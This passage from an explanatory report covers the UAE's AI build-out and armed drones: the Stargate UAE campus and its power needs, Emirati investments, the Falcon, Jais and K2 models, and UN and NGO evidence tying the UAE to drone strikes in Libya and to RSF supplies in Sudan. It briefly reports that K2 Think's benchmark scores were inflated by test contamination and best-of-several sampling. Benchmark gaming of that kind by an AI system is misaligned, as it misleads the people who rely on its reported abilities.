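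The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Being near the base may put the data centre closer to air defences, but it is also next to an obvious target.

Reuters spoke to six people about the redesign, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Four said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, interceptors against drones and missiles, and electronic jamming. They might put the most sensitive facilities, including those with military data, inside the mountains of the northern emirates. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the government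 was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This does not contradict the sources, since G42 could finish the first gigawatt on schedule and still move the other four. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that work on the campus continued, with measures to protect workers at the height of the war.

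Spreading data centres across several sites would make a single strike less damaging, but each extra site needs its own power connection, cooling, guards and export controls. Each data centre can answer users' questions on its own, so spreading them out matters little for that work. Training one large model across several sites is harder, because the chips must exchange data constantly.

### Electricity

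If the campus drew 5 GW all year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. That would add about 25 percent to national demand, which is 173 TWh according to an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Chambers cites. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, also puts the campus at a quarter of current demand. The campus would use slightly more electricity than the UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, produces in a year. The first 200 MW would add only about 1 percent to national demand.

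The developers plan to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Abu Dhabi has earmarked almost $82 billion over ten years to expand its grid and make it greener, according to Warner (2026), in *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future*. The emirate expects its electricity demand to double by 2050 and its generating capacity to reach 50 GW, according to Rahman (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*. The money and land are available, but a quarter of today's demand is a lot to add by the end of the decade.

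Wood Mackenzie doesn't seem to expect Stargate UAE to be running at full load in 2030. The consultancy forecast in March 2026 that all the UAE's data centres would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would use almost 9 TWh at full load. Either the forecast is too low, which Chambers treats as possible, or much of the campus will be finished late or run well below capacity.

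### Money abroad

The UAE is also buying into the American companies that will use its data centres. MGX has invested in three competing AI developers, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and in the data company Databricks. Its minority stakes bring a share of any profits but little control. Some of the recipients have been uneasy about Gulf money. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that such investment would probably enrich dictators, but that the company would seek it anyway because staying at the frontier was so expensive.

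MGX is a founding investor in Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi cluster and further Emirati investment in the American sites as parts of one agreement. In October 2025 a group that includes MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. Aligned had about 5 GW of capacity in operation or planned, as much as the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE has promised to match in the United States what it builds at home, but buying an existing company does not by itself add a data centre, so it is hard to say how far such deals fulfil that promise.

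MGX, Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and France's state investment bank Bpifrance are partners in a planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris. The UAE pledged $1 billion in November 2025 for AI projects in Africa.

### Falcon and Jais

Different organisations make the language models Falcon and Jais, though people often treat them as one Emirati project. Falcon comes from TII, the government laboratory. Jais comes from Inception, a G42 company, working with MBZUAI and the Californian chip maker Cerebras. The two also began with different aims, and Falcon, the more famous, was not originally an Arabic model.

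TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was among the largest open-weight models in the world. According to TII's paper on the Falcon series, the model has 180 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from filtered web pages in English and other European languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. The licence allowed commercial use, but anyone who wanted to sell access to the model as a hosted service needed TII's permission.

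The number of operations in a training run is, by a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Falcon 180B, this gives 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 GB300 chips running at a third of its rated speed could do this in about half a day, so the first phase of Stargate UAE would have far more computing power than anything TII had in 2023.

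The first Jais, released in August 2023 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, was much smaller, at 13 billion parameters. Its developers had collected only 55 billion tokens of Arabic text, whereas a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter calls for 260 billion for a model of this size.

According to the Jais paper, the model's developers added machine-translated English text to their Arabic data, bringing the Arabic total to about 72 billion tokens. They trained the model on this text 1.6 times on average, for 116 billion tokens of Arabic training. The rest of the training data was 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code, on the theory that facts and reasoning learned in English would carry over to Arabic. They also built a vocabulary balanced between the two languages, because vocabularies designed for English split Arabic words into many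 small fragments, which makes training slower and more expensive.

The method worked. Jais beat the other open models of the time on Arabic tests and stayed competitive in English with models trained on far more English text. But translated text mostly carries over the subjects and assumptions of English writers, so a model learns Arabic from it better than it learns Arab history or law.

### The newer models

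TII's Falcon-H1 series of 2025 goes up to 34 billion parameters and combines the usual transformer design with a second kind of layer that needs less memory for long texts. In January 2026, TII added Arabic versions and Falcon H1R, a reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters. TII reported that Falcon H1R scored 83 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, scored 93 percent with almost a hundred times as many parameters. Falcon H1R is impressive for its size, but a mathematics test overstates the overall ability of small models, which can store much less general knowledge.

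Jais 2 followed in December 2025, with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it from scratch on more than 600 billion Arabic tokens, about eight times as many as they had for the first version. In 2024, by contrast, they had built some Jais models by adapting Llama 2, an American model from Meta.

MBZUAI's model series, K2, is unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think in September 2025 as a rival to much larger systems. It was a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed its results. They found that some test problems had also appeared in its training data, and that the developers had let K2 Think choose the best of several answers but given rival models only one attempt.

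MBZUAI replaced the Chinese base model a few months later. K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, is built on a 70-billion-parameter model that the university trained itself. MBZUAI also publishes the training data and code for its K2 base models, which most open-weight developers do not release. Outside researchers can therefore study how such a model learns, which may matter longer than its scores. The university's foundation-model institute also has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris.

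In early 2026, Chinese open-weight models were well ahead of all of these. The Emirati models are strongest in Arabic and at small sizes, where a modest budget achieves more.

### Condor Galaxy and Cerebras

The computer that trained the first Jais model was in Santa Clara, California. It was the first machine in Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine supercomputers that G42 and Cerebras announced in July 2023. Cerebras makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips, so that data travels shorter distances. The machine linked 64 Cerebras systems, and the Jais team used 16 of them for the final training run. The next two machines were also in the United States, so G42 could train models on advanced American hardware without exporting any of it.

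The arrangement made Cerebras dependent on one buyer. G42 supplied 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024 and had agreed to invest $335 million. When Cerebras applied to list its shares that autumn, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that can block foreign stakes on security grounds, was reviewing G42's investment. The two companies changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and the committee cleared the investment in March 2025. By then the review had delayed the listing for months.

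### How sovereign the result is

At the launch of Stargate UAE, Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, called it "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure". The computers are on Emirati soil, which is one possible meaning of sovereignty. A stricter test is who could take away each part of the project.

| Part | Who could withdraw it | What the UAE would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, by ending G42's exemption in April 2027 or refusing licences; Nvidia, by ending sales and support | Chips already installed, which age quickly |
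| Cloud operation | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE; Microsoft and Amazon for their own clouds | Buildings, power and G42's own cloud staff |
| Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT | The developer, almost at once | Nothing that runs |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once the UAE has a copy | The whole model |
| Data | The operator, by cutting off access | Any copies held on Emirati-run systems |
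| Staff | The employees themselves, or a foreign employer that recalls them | Emirati specialists and foreigners who choose to stay |

The UAE is most independent in open-weight models. It could keep using Falcon, Jais and K2 for years on chips it already has, and Alibaba could not withdraw the Qwen model on which the first K2 Think was built. But training competitive successors would take new chips.

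Keeping servers in the UAE does not by itself give the country full control of the data on them. Under the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, US courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. G42 is also piloting the monitoring display it promised to Washington, which tracks every workload cryptographically and in real time, according to the UAE Embassy. The embassy presents this as a reason to trust the UAE, and it may well be a condition of getting the chips. It also lets the US government watch how the UAE uses its most important computers.

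Staff may be the hardest resource for the UAE to secure by contract. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the country's population, and its AI laboratories recruit heavily abroad. Long-term visas and high pay encourage specialists to stay, but Iran's attacks gave them reason to leave for their own safety.

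## Armed drones: the UAE's own industry, Libya and Sudan

The UAE builds armed drones in Abu Dhabi and flies others bought from China. It is also accused of passing Chinese drones to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary force that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023. Journalists sometimes describe all these drones as AI weapons, although their software does different jobs.

| Drones | What the software does | What a person decides |
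|---|---|---|
| Made in the UAE, such as EDGE Group's Hunter 2-S swarm | Flies each drone, keeps the formation and, according to EDGE, coordinates the attack | Whether to launch and at what; EDGE has not made clear how much a person must approve after that |
| Chinese, flown by the UAE: the Wing Loong II | Keeps the aircraft stable and on course, and steers its missile to a laser spot | A remote crew finds the target, marks it with the laser and fires |
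| Chinese, allegedly passed to the RSF: the CH-95 or FH-95 | Much the same as on the Wing Loong II | A remote crew chooses the target and releases the weapon |

Nearly all the evidence from Libya and Sudan concerns remotely piloted aircraft, such as the Wing Loong II. Their strikes may be evidence of embargo violations or war crimes, but not of the use of autonomous weapons.

### EDGE Group and Anduril

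Abu Dhabi created EDGE in November 2019 by merging about 25 defence companies. Faisal Al Bannai, now its chairman, was its first chief executive. The Reach-S, one of EDGE's larger drones, is operated by a remote crew. It can stay in the air for about a day and carry small guided bombs.

EDGE also makes loitering munitions, small drones that circle an area and then dive into a target and explode. It introduced its QX series in 2021 and said that AI helped the drones strike within a metre of the aiming point. A person can still choose that point. EDGE went further with the Hunter 2-S in 2022, saying that the drones share information, keep their positions relative to one another and make decisions as a group. No combat record is available to test these sales claims.

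EDGE seldom names foreign buyers of its armed drones. It has announced exports of other equipment, such as warships for Angola under a 2023 contract worth €1 billion. Algeria flies armed drones from Adcom Systems, a separate Abu Dhabi manufacturer.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The UAE was one of 11 countries that abstained. The resolution only asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, so the UAE declined to support even a discussion of limits.

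EDGE's main partner in autonomy is Anduril, an American arms company. In November 2025 they announced a joint venture to design and build drones in the UAE, starting with Omen, which takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. Kamel (2025) reports that a UAE customer had reserved the first 50. EDGE is investing almost $200 million, on top of the $850 million Anduril had already spent on the technology, and the companies plan to reach full-rate production by the end of 2028, according to Zawya's *EDGE Group and Anduril Industries to form landmark UAE-US joint venture*. The venture still needed final approval from both governments when it was announced, according to Defence Industry Europe's *EDGE and Anduril to launch joint venture in UAE*.

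Omen will use Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, according to Army Recognition's *Anduril and EDGE Launch Omen Hybrid-Electric VTOL Drone in UAE-US Joint Venture* (2025). The drone can fly a mission without a pilot steering it, but that does not mean it can choose whom to attack. An OECD monitor of AI incidents lists the project as a possible future hazard and records no harm so far (OECD, *US-UAE Joint Venture to Develop AI-Powered Autonomous Military Drones*, 2025).

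### What the July 2026 rule changed for drones

The American rule that eased chip exports in July 2026 also removed a barrier for Emirati drone makers. Until then, exporters faced extra limits if they knew a buyer in the UAE would use their goods in a drone or missile with a range of at least 300 kilometres. These limits could cover goods, such as an engine or a computer, that would not otherwise need a licence. Similar limits applied to Americans who worked on such projects. The rule lifted both sets of limits, according to the Federal Register text.

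Items on the Commerce Department's missile-technology list still need authorisation, but the rule makes it easier to obtain for some buyers. These include the UAE's armed forces, which can now receive certain military items without an individual licence. For complete drones, this exception covers only models that cannot carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). Sellers can also ask the department to extend the exception to military aircraft, vehicles and ships.

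EDGE gains less than the armed forces because this exception, like the one for chips, excludes state-owned corporations. But the limits on long-range drones ended for the whole country, which should help EDGE buy ordinary American parts and hire American engineers. The department expected the entire rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. It did not mention Sudan in its published reasons for the rule.

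### Libya: from missile fragments to a UAE air base

The UN Security Council has banned arms transfers to Libya since 2011, and a panel of experts investigates breaches. The panel found that at least one Emirati Wing Loong I, an earlier model, had been at Al Khadim air base in eastern Libya from June 2016. The base was in territory held by Khalifa Haftar, the commander who attacked the UN-recognised government in Tripoli in April 2019.

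The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2019) identified a Chinese laser-guided missile, the Blue Arrow 7, from fragments of a strike near Tripoli on 20 April 2019 and from images of three more attacks that week. An aircraft can fire such a missile accurately only after engineers have adapted the aiming and release software and tested the aircraft and missile together. The panel found only one aircraft in Libya that met this condition, the Wing Loong II. In August a Wing Loong II crashed, and five Blue Arrow 7s lay nearby.

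Only China, Kazakhstan and the UAE used the missile, according to the defence publisher Jane's. The panel established that the drones had not come directly from China or their manufacturer, and concluded that the UAE had broken the embargo by moving them to Libya after buying them. The panel reached this conclusion partly by elimination, but the earlier sighting at Al Khadim makes it much stronger.

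The Wing Loong II also had a satellite link, so it could operate anywhere in Libya and its crew could have been in another country. Haftar's forces also had a small Emirati-designed reconnaissance drone, the Yabhon-HMD. The panel considered that its presence was almost certainly a breach too, but was still investigating who had supplied it.

The best-documented strike hit a military academy in Tripoli shortly after 9 p.m. on 4 January 2020, while about 50 unarmed cadets were drilling. It killed 26 of them, according to the BBC's *UAE implicated in lethal drone strike in Libya* (2020), or 30, according to the Tripoli government's health ministry. Haftar's forces denied responsibility and suggested a local mortar shell might have caused the explosion.

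BBC journalists matched images of the shrapnel to a known weapon, the Blue Arrow 7 missile, which ruled out a mortar. The Wing Loong II drone was the only aircraft over Tripoli that month that could fire the missile. The journalists found that Wing Loong IIs were flying from only one Libyan base at the time, Al Khadim, and that the UAE had supplied and operated the drones there. According to an arms register, the UAE bought 15 Wing Loongs and 350 Blue Arrow 7s in 2017.

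The evidence identifying the missile and the drone is very strong. The drone's base is a little less certain, because the UN panel had also seen Wing Loongs at Jufra, in central Libya, as late as September 2019. No public evidence names the crew or the person who ordered the strike. But the UAE moved at least nine Wing Loong IIs from Al Khadim to Egypt in February 2020, according to the panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The move suggests that the UAE controlled the aircraft and had not simply given them to Haftar.

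The panel found that the academy strike had almost certainly violated humanitarian law, because the cadets were not taking part in the fighting. Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2020) used similar evidence to attribute to the UAE another strike, which killed eight civilians at a factory. Its researcher found the remains of at least four Blue Arrow 7 missiles there and no sign of a military target.

The UAE had denied any military involvement in Libya and said that it supported the UN peace process. It did not answer the BBC's questions about the academy. The panel said that the UAE, like Jordan and Turkey, had breached its duty to cooperate by not giving the panel detailed answers about arms supplies.

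Libya's place in the history of autonomous weapons comes from a Turkish drone used against the side the UAE backed. The panel reported in 2021 that forces loyal to the Tripoli government had used the Kargu-2, a loitering munition programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not document a case in which a Kargu-2 had selected and killed someone by itself.

The UAE may since have reduced its role. The panel's latest report, which covers October 2024 to February 2026, lists five other states in breach of the embargo, including Egypt and Turkey, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026).

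### Sudan: where the RSF gets its drones

The RSF began the war as light infantry without an air force. It used short-range drones in Khartoum in the first weeks and long-range ones from 2025. No contract or delivery record for these drones is public, so the case that the UAE supplied them combines several kinds of evidence.

Satellite images provide the clearest evidence that the RSF has the drones. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) reports that Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab counted six in April 2025 at Nyala airport, in the RSF's Darfur stronghold. The lab identified them as CH-95s or FH-95s, two similar Chinese models. The images cannot show who paid for the drones or sent them.

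Weapon fragments link the UAE more closely to the RSF's supplies. In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese GB50A guided bombs, which drones can drop, and Chinese AH-4 howitzers in Sudan. It concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them, because arms-trade records showed the UAE as the howitzer's only foreign buyer. An Emirati official replied that the howitzer had been on the international market for nearly a decade. Amnesty's argument is fairly strong for the howitzers but weaker for the bombs, for which it had no similar sales record.

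An earlier leaked report by UN experts on Sudan found "credible" evidence that cargo planes were bringing weapons for the RSF to an airport in Chad several times a week, according to Shah and Cornish's *UAE denies sending weapons to paramilitary group in Sudan war*. The most direct claim about drones comes from US intelligence agencies, which believed the UAE had increased its deliveries to the RSF, including Chinese drones, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025. The agencies have not published their evidence.

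No wreck, serial number or satellite image appears to have confirmed that the RSF has had a Wing Loong. Some confusion may come from a September 2024 New York Times report that the UAE was itself flying Wing Loong IIs over Sudan from an airfield in Chad, to watch the battlefield and escort arms convoys. If the report is correct, the UAE took part in the war with its own aircraft, but that does not mean the RSF received any of them. The GB50A bomb is not proof either, because several types of Chinese drone can carry it.

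### The UN mission and the Colombian drone crews

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a network of people and companies in the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. A finding about people and companies in the UAE is also narrower than a finding that the government ordered the shipments. A summary by the Darfur Network for Human Rights, published in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), identifies Nyala airport as a main entry point for the supplies.

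The mission also documented former Colombian soldiers operating combat drones and artillery alongside the RSF, and estimated their number at 350 to 2,000. Their presence supports the view that the RSF's larger drones depend on trained crews and do not choose their own targets.

Human Rights Watch has come closest to connecting these men with the Emirati state. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026) presents evidence that an Abu Dhabi security company, Global Security Services Group, has hired hundreds of Colombians since 2024. The company is licensed to work for the government and has links to the ruling family. The Colombians passed through two government sites in the UAE, including a military base at Ghiyathi. Some were in El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, when the RSF captured it in October 2025 and carried out mass killings.

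In a second Human Rights Watch report, published on 7 December 2026 and carried in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), Colombian fighters said that men who appeared to be Emirati officers had trained them at Ghiyathi to use drones. Three Colombians and three former RSF officers said that Emirati authorities had sent instructions to the Colombians, and at times to RSF commanders, through an encrypted messaging app.

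The report relies on interviews with seven Colombians and 11 former RSF officers. Ten of those officers had defected to Sudan's army, which has long accused the UAE, so they had a motive to support its accusations. The Colombians had no such tie, which makes them more valuable witnesses, but most could only infer from uniforms and surroundings that their trainers were Emirati officers.

An older UN finding makes the account of Ghiyathi more plausible. The Libya panel reported in 2021 that an Emirati company had recruited 611 Sudanese men under false pretences, and that Emirati officers had trained them at a camp in Al-Ghayathi, another spelling of Ghiyathi. The company then sent 276 of them to Libya without telling them where they were going.

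### Could drones from Nyala hit Port Sudan?

In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital on the Red Sea, cutting off its electricity and halting humanitarian flights. Zaidan writes that the drones Yale saw at Nyala have a range of 250 kilometres and could reach the city. This cannot be right, because Nyala is about 1,550 kilometres away in a straight line.

The 250-kilometre figure may be how far a ground station can control the drone by radio, rather than how far it can fly on its fuel. With a satellite link, a CH-95 or FH-95 might go much farther, but nobody has shown that the RSF's aircraft have one. The attackers could also have launched from somewhere closer or used one-way drones. A person enters the target's coordinates before launch, and software flies the drone there.

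Zaidan acknowledges that the type of drone is still disputed. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, found that fragments from Port Sudan resembled those from an earlier RSF attack in Darfur. The resemblance is reasonable evidence that the RSF was responsible, but it doesn't show where the drones took off.

### The army's drones and the civilian toll

Sudan's army also has foreign drones. The UN mission verified that the army had used the Turkish Bayraktar Akinci, a large remotely piloted aircraft, and Yiha III loitering munitions. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, headlined its story *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026). The mission's inquiry into the army's suppliers is at an earlier stage than its work on the RSF, so the published evidence may understate how much outside help the army receives.

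The mission said drone strikes killed more than 1,000 people in the first five months of 2026, according to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026). Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, said drones killed more than 1,100 civilians between January and June, about four-fifths of all recorded civilian deaths. Neither total separates people killed by the RSF from those killed by the army.

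The mission held the RSF responsible for strikes in Kalogi, South Kordofan, that hit a kindergarten, then the rescuers, then a vehicle taking casualties to hospital. The strikes killed 114 people, about 60 of them children. It held the army responsible for a strike on a teaching hospital in Ad-Da'ein that killed at least 70 people and one on a market in Yabus that killed at least 13. It found that some attacks by each side may amount to war crimes.

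### Denials, sanctions and arms sales

The UAE denies all of this. It said after the mission's report that it was "not involved in the civil war in Sudan" and had armed neither side, according to Al-Monitor's *UN's Sudan probe says foreign fighters fuelling conflict* (2026). It also called the allegations a false media campaign. Human Rights Watch sent the UAE its December findings only four days before publication and received no reply.

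Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice in March 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case two months later because the UAE had never accepted its jurisdiction over such disputes. The judges did not examine whether the UAE had armed the RSF, though Emirati officials called the dismissal a vindication.

Other governments have mostly acted against individuals. The UN, the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned Álvaro Quijano, a retired Colombian officer living in the UAE, for recruiting fighters. In August 2026 the United States urged the Security Council to extend its arms embargo on Darfur to all of Sudan. In September Britain and its partners called on every state to stop supporting the warring sides, in the UK government's *Joint statement for the interactive dialogue on the UN Fact-Finding Mission*.

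No major supplier appears to have stopped selling arms to the UAE over Sudan. Italy did cancel licences for bombs and missiles in 2021 because of the fighting in Yemen, but it lifted its restrictions two years later. US Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, said in January 2025 that official briefings had confirmed that the UAE was arming the RSF. They have tried to make American arms sales to the UAE conditional on the UAE ending that support. The Trump administration approved a further $1.4 billion of helicopters and aircraft parts for the UAE that May, and in June the Senate voted down an attempt to block the sale.
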